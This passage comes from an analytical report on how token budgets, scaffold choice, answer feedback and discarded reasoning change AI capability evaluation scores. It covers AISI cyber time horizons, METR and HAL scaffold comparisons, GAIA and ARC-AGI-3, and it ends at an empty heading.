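The token budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI's 80% cyber horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. It did this twice with the same runs, first counting only successes within 2.5 million tokens, then all successes within 50 million. The horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and one recent model's rose from around 40 minutes to around 4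 hours.

The 14-hour figure is rough. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, so the figure appears to be an extrapolation. AISI wrote at the time that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. It keeps the cap in its long-running series for this reason and to make results comparable over time, but acknowledges that capped results understate what the models can do.

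The rate of progress also depends on the budget. AISI estimated in February 2026 that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the smaller budget gave a doubling time of 4.7 months over that period too, the larger one would give about 2.9 months. In a year, the horizon would then grow by a factor of about 6 with the smaller budget and about 17 with the larger.

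### Why a cap hides more of a newer model's ability

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled human would need. Tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needed 1.6 to 2 times as many. AISI also gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These examples rise faster than the fitted relationship, so they are not safe guides for setting a budget.

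A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, five need under 2 million tokens and five need between 5 million and 40 million. An older model can solve only the short ones, however long it works, while a newer model can solve all ten. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, both score 50%. With a cap of 50 million, the newer model scores 100% and the older one still scores 50%. The lower cap reduces only the newer model's score, because the older model would fail the long tasks anyway.

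McFadyen and colleagues found signs of this in their task-level results. They split progress into reach (which tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many output tokens it uses on them). Reach improved across generations on all six benchmarks they analysed, including the capture-the-flag tasks, where the gains were mostly on the harder tasks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, ranking the models by release date gave almost the same order as ranking them by how much they gained from each tenfold increase in tokens. The two orders were nearly unrelated on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, so the extra loss for newer models does not apply to every benchmark.

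Better efficiency has the opposite effect. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the regression by McFadyen and colleagues implies that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on tasks it could solve, or about 40% as many on tasks that every model could solve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's successful runs would cost much less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same token prices. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours in human time on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens. The time a task takes a human is evidently a loose guide to how many tokens a particular model will need for it.

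A newer model may thus need fewer tokens for old tasks and more for the new ones it can now do. A token cap is most misleading when the test includes long tasks that only the newer model can do. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a related distinction about rising token use in general, which may come from models using more compute on the same tasks or from models completing larger tasks. An evaluator needs task-level data to distinguish the two.

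A shared limit can also penalise the weaker model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit design, a time limit stopped GLM-5.3 Flash in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra also scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Extra time might have helped GLM-5.3 Flash, so its score is less certain than Astra's. Comparing the share of each model's runs that end at the limit is a simple way to spot a cap that may have affected one model more than another.

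### One long run or ten short ones

With the total number of tokens fixed, an evaluator can still choose between one long run and several short ones. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. To keep the comparison fair, McFadyen and colleagues divided a total budget of B tokens into k runs of B/k tokens each. If c of n recorded runs solved the task within B/k tokens, then

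pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random all failed. With ten recorded runs, three of which succeeded within 5 million tokens, the estimate for two runs of 5 million each is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

Splitting the budget into several short runs helps if each has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose one run of 10 million tokens solves a task 30% of the time. Ten runs of 1 million tokens do better only if each has more than a 3.5% chance, since 1 − 0.965¹⁰ is about 30%. On tasks with the kind of steep step Jorgensen and colleagues describe, a run that stops before the step has almost no chance, so ten such runs are little better than one.

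| Benchmark, at its full cap | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget above which ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M |

Models answer the questions in the top two benchmarks without tools, so starting over loses little progress. The other three benchmarks require work in an environment, where a new run has to repeat the early steps. Cyber attacks on a network resemble these three, though the study did not include its cyber data in this analysis.

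Some of the HealthBench gain is probably an artefact of noisy grading. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, graded the answers on a scale where full marks are 1, and the differences between its scores and the consensus of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24. These errors don't cancel under pass@10, which requires only one success in ten runs, because a score that is too low in one run doesn't undo a score that is too high in another. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors do cancel, because they are as often too low as too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader almost never accepted a wrong answer, so that gain is more trustworthy.

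Splitting the token budget into shorter runs generally helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on Terminal-Bench. An evaluator who replaces long runs with many short ones, to save time or reduce noise, may therefore narrow the measured gap between model generations even if no model gets fewer tokens in total.

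A token budget can also be split among several agents that work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that central coordination improved performance by 81% on financial tasks that divide naturally into parts. On tasks where each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement reduced performance, by 39% to 70%. A network intrusion is mostly sequential, but some parts, such as scanning many machines, could run in parallel.

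### Repeated answers and feedback

A single run can also contain several attempts at an answer. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, allowing more than one submission raised success on every benchmark, by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and up to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. 90% of the improvement came within three submissions on FrontierMath and within twelve or thirteen on Humanity's Last Exam.

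Feedback on correctness made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points if it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. The study excluded multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam so that a model could not try each option, but persistent guessing may still have worked on some questions with short answers.

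Even without feedback, the scoring rule was generous because it counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, because models that found a correct fix kept it.

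Feedback is realistic when the real task would provide it too. A programmer can run the code, and a proof checker can verify a proof. An attacker can see whether a password works or a file has downloaded, so telling a model that it has captured the flag adds little information. But someone who asks for a laboratory procedure may learn whether it works only after weeks of effort, so a test that gave the model this feedback immediately would overstate what that person could achieve. The same applies to pass@k, because ten attempts help more than one only if the user can recognise a successful attempt.

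Feedback may also favour one family of models over another. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, Opus 4.6 was the only model still improving at the cap. With feedback, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4 were both still improving, while all three GPT models had levelled off. With only six models, this could be chance.

### Plateaus and lost ground

Good evidence also shows that larger budgets often add little. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first study of time horizons, all the models improved with more tokens, but most levelled off far below their token limits, so small budgets were reasonable for them. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr similarly accepts the shorter time limit for AI agents in a 2025 test that gave human researchers four times as long, because the best agents of the time stopped improving after a few hours.

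Cyber tests can show plateaus too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits for two anonymous models. A much larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench. On an easier cyber benchmark, Intercode, nearly all successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and the other model solved more than half the tasks within 125,000. The study suggests that a model may keep using tokens without getting closer to a solution. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) similarly assumes that agents' scores flatten sooner than humans' as spending grows, and considers this accurate for most tasks today.

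But a plateau can also come from the protocol. To avoid wasting tokens, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a separate model judged that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. In the condition without feedback, this rule ended between 92% and 100% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench. Few of those runs came near the token cap, so the curves flatten partly because the models settled on an answer and the scaffold then stopped them. Another scaffold might have led them to try a different approach. The HealthBench results show that a protocol like this one can stop producing gains, but they don't show that the models can do no better.

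AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A rising average across generations can hide these declines, so a new model's higher overall score on a threshold test does not prove that it can do every dangerous task its predecessor could.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. If enough of it could make up for less training, an evaluator would have to test a weaker model on a much larger budget before dismissing it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude).

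The figures behind the estimate give a smaller number. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is still within the range of one to two orders that Ruiloba Portilla cites from earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson. This ratio is for tokens, though, and if the larger models use three times as many operations per token, the smaller ones need only about five times as much computation to reach the same score.

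Neither ratio should be treated as a constant. The comparison uses the best scorers in each band of training compute, and those models differ in age and training methods as well as size. Ruiloba Portilla also compares two open OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model benefited more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks.

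On a capability curve, the horizontal distance between two models at the same score shows how much more inference compute one needs to match the other. This distance exists only for scores that both models can reach. A smaller model might match a larger one on science questions by using 14 times as many tokens. But on The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before it had used its 100 million tokens, so no measured amount of extra inference compute would have let it match Mythos Preview's result on that test.

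## Why one scaffold does not suit every model equally

McFadyen and colleagues ran all six models in one simple scaffold, so their curves can't show whether a different scaffold would have helped some models more than others. Other researchers have changed the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. Some found almost no effect, and others found that a new scaffold nearly doubled a model's score. The effect matters for a comparison if it differs between the models.

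### What four scaffolds do

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". It uses the same kind of loop as Cybench's scaffold, with the model doing some reasoning before each action. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* documents a version that allows only one submission by default. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a cyber test in which nine models from two developers each made ten attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks in a ReAct scaffold.

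Triframe, which METR developed, calls the model several times before each action. The first call produces advice on strategy, several parallel calls then propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold runs only the highest-rated one. For example, a model that has found a login page on a target server might try a default password straight away in ReAct. In Triframe, the advice might be to learn more about the server first, and the three proposals might be to scan for open ports, read the page's source code or try the default password. With one adviser, three proposals and two raters, Triframe makes six calls to the model for every action, while ReAct makes one. A model with a fixed token budget therefore gets fewer actions in Triframe, so the extra deliberation has to improve its choice of actions enough to compensate.

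Codex and Claude Code are commercial products for programmers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's Codex as an agent that runs on the user's own machine and changes software. Its loop is similar to ReAct's, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents, which are separate loops with their own instructions, to search a body of code or plan the next steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also lists a tool for asking the user questions, which is useless in an automated test. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than ReAct or Triframe, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

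### How a model comes to fit a scaffold

A developer can train a model inside the scaffold it sells, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. The model then picks up habits suited to that scaffold, such as how it formats tool calls and when it stops for a reply from the user. Some of these habits may be useless or harmful in other scaffolds.

Suppose model A was trained to edit a file by quoting the old text and its replacement, and model B was trained to write a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. A scaffold that accepts only patches suits B better. Model A can follow instructions for writing patches, but it will probably make more mistakes, and every rejected edit uses up tokens and a turn. Some scaffolds differ more from what a model was trained to do. The HAL leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold requires the model to write Python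 code for every action, even a web search, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues explain in a 2026 analysis of HAL's results.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much this training matters. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic can both train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt Claude Code to Claude, but they say they can't tell from their data whether Anthropic already benefits from doing so.

### Scaffold effects and interactions

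In this invented example, two models each attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Model B | 55% | 65% | −10 |

Model A leads by 5 points in scaffold X, and model B leads by 15 in scaffold Y. The interaction between model and scaffold is the difference between the two entries in the last column:

interaction = (60 − 50) − (55 − 65) = 20 points

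The interaction is also the amount by which A's lead changes, from +5 to −15. A scaffold that added 10 points to both scores would have an interaction of zero and not change the ranking. Changing the scaffold reverses a ranking only if the interaction works against the leader and is larger than the original lead.

In this example, switching from scaffold X to Y has an average effect of zero, because A loses as much as B gains. A study that reported only the average would wrongly suggest that the choice of scaffold didn't matter.

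Interactions are harder to measure than scores because they combine four scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a single score. With 100 tasks and one run per task, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so an interaction of 20 points is only two standard errors from zero. An interaction of 10 points would need about 400 tasks to be equally clear, but many scaffold studies use 50 or fewer. Comparing results task by task reduces the error somewhat, because a hard task tends to be hard in all four combinations of model and scaffold.

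### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most of its time horizons with ReAct and Triframe, and sceptics ask whether products built for software engineering would do better. In February 2026, a METR researcher tested this. METR had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the researcher measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, with small changes to show the models how many tokens they had left and to retry requests that timed out.

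The researcher then read transcripts from tasks on which a product did much worse than METR's own scaffold. Some of these failures occurred because the scoring code had rejected correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. The researcher also checked the runs for cheating.

METR compared the time horizons with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

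Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so the researcher reran that combination with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts contain signs that the products' design for interactive use hindered the models. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs with a report to a nonexistent user, offering, for example, to save the changes. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 recognised only at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them on a script that never printed the results.

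These results are good evidence that METR had not badly underestimated the two models by using its own scaffolds. Earlier checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement from the commercial products. But the test does not show that the choice among reasonable scaffolds is unimportant. In METR's preliminary data, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while the opposite was true of GPT-5. If that holds up, Claude Code and Codex were each compared with the METR scaffold that better suited the model, and using either METR scaffold for both models would have put one at a disadvantage.

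METR did not report results for Opus 4.5 in Codex or GPT-5 in Claude Code, so the test can't show how much each product favours its own developer's models. The researcher thought that GPT-5-Codex might be much better than GPT-5 at using Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, which still leaves room for a large effect.

### Larger effects on other tests

HAL found a much larger effect on CORE-Bench Hard, in which a model must reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code. It has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, but it does involve many steps at a command line. HAL had been comparing models in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, until the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted results from a scaffold that used Claude Code. HAL's pages for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* give these scores:

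| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.5 appeared to be worse than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but was far ahead of it in Claude Code. Changing the scaffold shifted the gap between the two models by about 44 points.

Opus 4.1's lead in CORE-Agent could easily be chance. The benchmark has 45 tasks and each score comes from a single run, so a 9-point lead is a difference of four tasks. The full leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows that Opus 4.1 scored only 42.2% in CORE-Agent when HAL gave it a higher reasoning setting. Opus 4.5's gain in Claude Code was 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

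*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the HAL team, offers two possible explanations for why Opus 4.5 scored higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. The newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The team does not know which is right. It also found grading errors, and correcting them raised the score of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code to 95%. The leaderboard shows a corrected score only for that entry, so the 95% is not comparable to the 42% from CORE-Agent.

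Starace ran a controlled experiment on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each answered 53 easier and 86 harder questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second used separate model calls to plan, act and rate, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting.

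On the harder questions, the three-role scaffold beat ReAct by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and 19 for Haiku 4.5, but by only 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 2 for GPT-5.5. Its advantage over ReAct was thus about 26 points larger for Opus 4.7 than for GPT-5.5.

That figure leaves out attempts that ran into a software fault affecting only the Anthropic models. If those attempts count as failures, Opus 4.7's gain falls to 14 points. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so some of the gain may come from the tools. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before they act.

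The three-role and planning scaffolds had identical tools, but the effect of switching between them still depended on the model. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 scored about 84% in the three-role scaffold and 85% in the planning scaffold. Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% in the planning scaffold, clearly less than in the three-role scaffold or ReAct.

In the experiment, more capable models depended less on their scaffold when the questions were easier, but not when they were harder. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. Only the easier questions fit the prediction Starace made before the experiment, and Epoch AI's similar view, that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Dangerous-capability tests include many tasks near the limit of what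 the best models can do, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a strong model will make up for a poor scaffold.

A change of scaffold can have a very large effect on software repair scores without changing a ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports scores from HAL on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so the interaction between model and scaffold was zero for this pair, and Sonnet kept its 22-point lead. The smaller model o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, about 14 more than GPT-5.

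On the full benchmark, Epoch AI found smaller differences between scaffolds, at most 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These two maximums may come from different pairs of scaffolds, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much the effect of changing scaffolds depends on the model.

### The same score at a different cost

Two scaffolds can produce similar scores with very different amounts of compute. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But a solved task took up to 40 times as many tokens in OpenCode as in Goose. For Qwen, the 95% intervals for tokens per solved task were 21,000 to 40,000 in Goose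 and 733,000 to 1.84 million in OpenCode.

Part of the 40-fold difference in token use may arise because the scaffolds count tokens differently. The number of turns explains little of the difference. The scaffolds ranked in the same order by token use for both models, which suggests that token use depended mainly on the scaffold.

A tight token budget could turn this difference in token use into a difference in score. A limit of 200,000 tokens per task would probably leave most Goose runs unaffected but cut off many OpenCode runs. An evaluator who picked the best-scoring scaffold for each model under that limit might therefore pick the one that uses the fewest tokens, even if another would let the model do more with a larger budget.

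Gundlach and colleagues found still larger cost differences in HAL's data. In some cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that model progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so this saving equals roughly two years of progress. However, they compared cost-accuracy frontiers drawn across many models, so the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy may use a different model in each scaffold. HAL's cost figures also leave out savings from caching, which makes scaffolds that repeatedly process a long history look more expensive than they are.

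Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after allowing for price and benchmark. This result depends heavily on which scaffolds HAL included. Most comparisons are between a specialised scaffold and one particular general-purpose scaffold, and an even weaker alternative would make the specialised ones look better still. The researchers call their work a first pass and say that Claude Opus analysed the data under their guidance.

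Scaffolds did not always affect every model in the same way. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made models both cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, it helped some models and hurt others.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks, some of which need little from a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that reportedly solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that a frontier model can do most of this work with a command line and a simple loop. On cyber tasks, the scaffold may matter more as difficulty increases. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compared scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Claude Code and Codex each solved six of the seven easiest tasks. The gaps between scaffolds were much wider on the hard tasks, and one scaffold, CAI, solved none of them. A fifth scaffold,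 built on Mistral's Vibe, solved a task that the other four failed, but this may have been luck because each scaffold had only one attempt per task. The study is direct evidence that scaffolds matter in cyber tests, but it doesn't establish whether they favour some models over others.

Scaffold quality also matters. METR compared commercial products with scaffolds its staff had developed for long, unsupervised tasks. Many of HAL's large gaps come from comparing a specialised scaffold with a general one, and Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on the small version of SWE-bench Verified. A scaffold can also score well because it contains test questions. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark after finding questions from the test in its worked examples.

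Some differences between scaffolds appear only when the model's memory is tightly limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold. The first kept the whole conversation, while the second shortened old tool results as the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, and intervened when work stalled. With a very small window of about 20,000 tokens and an eight-minute limit, the second configuration raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a large window, the two did about equally well on the same benchmark. Much of this effect was shared across models, since three others also gained under the tight limits.

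Many of the studies are also small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold setting, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. Sonnet led Haiku by only one task in each setting, so the result is weaker evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold than the changes in rank suggest. The largest gap in Vats and Golev's study, 8 points, amounts to four tasks.

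Even large benchmarks are noisy when different teams submit the results. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public SWE-bench leaderboard and found that the best and worst scaffolds for the same model typically differed by 15.6 points. But repeat submissions of the same model in the same scaffold on different dates typically differed by 5.4 points. In one case, three submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, a spread of 23 points, probably because the developers had changed the scaffold between submissions.

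The same study fitted a formula in which each model and each scaffold adds a fixed number of points, with no interaction between them. The formula explained 98.9% of the variance, but this is weak evidence that interactions are small, because it had 16 adjustable parameters and only 20 scores to fit.

Comparing only the best and worst results from several scaffolds can inflate a gap further. If nine scaffolds were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score would still exceed the lowest by about 12 points on average. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) reports a median gap of 16 points across 64 pairs of results in which the same model ran in different scaffolds. For the SWE-bench pairs, Donahue chose each model's lowest and highest scores, which inflates the gap. The article also says that Claude Code beat CORE-Agent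 on every generation of Claude that HAL tested, but it omits Opus 4.1, which did worse in Claude Code. The article's median is therefore not a sound estimate of how much a typical change of scaffold matters.

Studies of rankings also disagree because they compare different ranges of models. Starace cites work by Ndzomga on 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but rankings stayed stable. Gundlach and colleagues found substantial reordering on most of HAL's benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar model rankings were across scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The values ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The interval for the web-browsing test ran from almost zero to 0.58.

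The value for CORE-Bench Hard is high even though Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 changed places there. Scores on that benchmark range from about 4% to 78%, so almost any working scaffold will separate the weakest models from the strongest. Comparisons of frontier models usually involve two models with similar scores, and a fairly small interaction between model and scaffold can reverse their order.

### When a scaffold changes the question

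Some scaffolds change what the model is asked to do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of safety-related behaviour, such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and in three scaffolds, for about 60,000 scored answers in total. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a prompt into parts for separate workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

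The map-reduce scaffold changed the test itself as well as how the model worked on it. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split the prompt. In a sample of 150 prompts, 75 contained options before the split, but at most five still did at any one worker's position. The workers therefore usually answered without the options, and a final call, which had them, turned the workers' answers into a choice.

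Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions can change scores a great deal, even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment on otherwise identical questions, Gringras found that models scored about 20 points higher on sycophancy and 5 points higher on bias when the questions were open-ended. They scored 9 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open-ended ones.

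The effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These changes differ by 35.6 points, but their average is only 1 point. Gringras calculated that scaffold type explained just 0.5% of the variation in outcomes across the whole study, but that figure describes the average effect, and individual models could still show large effects in opposite directions.

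These benchmarks measure a model's behavior rather than its dangerous capabilities. The same problem would most directly affect multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, since the MMLU result suggests that a model would look less capable without the answer options. Cyber tasks have no answer options, but they often depend on details in the instructions. If a scaffold splits a network attack among several subagents and fails to pass on a password from the original prompt, the subagents may spend their tokens looking for it. The result would then be weak evidence of whether the model could have carried out the attack.

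## Discarded reasoning and memory: the two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A scaffold can also discard a model's earlier reasoning. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. Like a long cyber attack, the games require a model to explore an unfamiliar system, remember what it learned and use it many steps later, although they don't test dangerous capabilities.

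### The games and the scoring rule

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game in the benchmark shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, without being told the rules or the goal. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It publishes 25 of the games and uses 55 "semi-private" ones for frontier models' official scores.

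The score depends on how few actions a model takes. For each level that it completes,

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

where human actions is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. A cap limits the credit for beating that figure. If people needed 10 actions and the model took 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Reasoning doesn't count as an action.

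This rule makes the score very sensitive to memory. A model that forgets what a key does has to try it again, and if such repeats double the number of actions it takes, it loses three-quarters of its score for the level. The later levels, which carry the most weight, also build on rules the player learned in earlier ones.

### What the model remembers after each action

The official set-up gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and that its entire reply will be carried to the next turn. However, the reply includes only the visible text, not the reasoning tokens that come before it, which OpenAI keeps hidden.

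OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how discarding reasoning affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the model works out that a red block moves only when a blue one touches it, plans six moves and presses the first key. The scaffold keeps the key press, the new grid and any note the model wrote in its reply. It discards the reasoning, including the plan for the other five moves. On the next turn, the model has to interpret the game again from the record of moves and notes.

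The scaffold also limited the length of the record, deleting the oldest messages once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 grids. The ARC-AGI-3 paper mentions a level that takes about 50 actions, and it allows models up to five times the median number of actions humans take. A model could therefore lose the record of a level's beginning before it reached the end.

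OpenAI's version used two features of its Responses API, an interface through which developers call its models. The first lets the model draw on the reasoning behind its previous response when the evaluator sends that response's identifier. Evaluators can't paste the reasoning into the next prompt instead, because OpenAI doesn't reveal it. The second feature replaces deletion with compaction, which AISI also used in its study of token budgets. OpenAI says it trains its models with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

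### GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games

On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official set-up. In OpenAI's set-up, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation that the model no longer had to work out the game again before every action. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

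OpenAI was testing its own model. It reports only the combined effect of the two features, so readers can't tell how much came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction. OpenAI also set its memory limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. It says this makes little difference because most of the text consists of grids, in which its tokeniser produces about one token per character.

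The result casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis of the models' failures. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning traces and attributed the failures to the models. GPT-5.5, for instance, would name the right idea but then reconsider what kind of game it was playing. A model that lost its reasoning after every action might well behave this way. Claude Opus 4.7 more often held on to a wrong theory, which looks less like memory loss. OpenAI's post gives no new score for GPT-5.5, so it doesn't establish how much of the original diagnosis was wrong.

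### GPT-6 Astra in both set-ups

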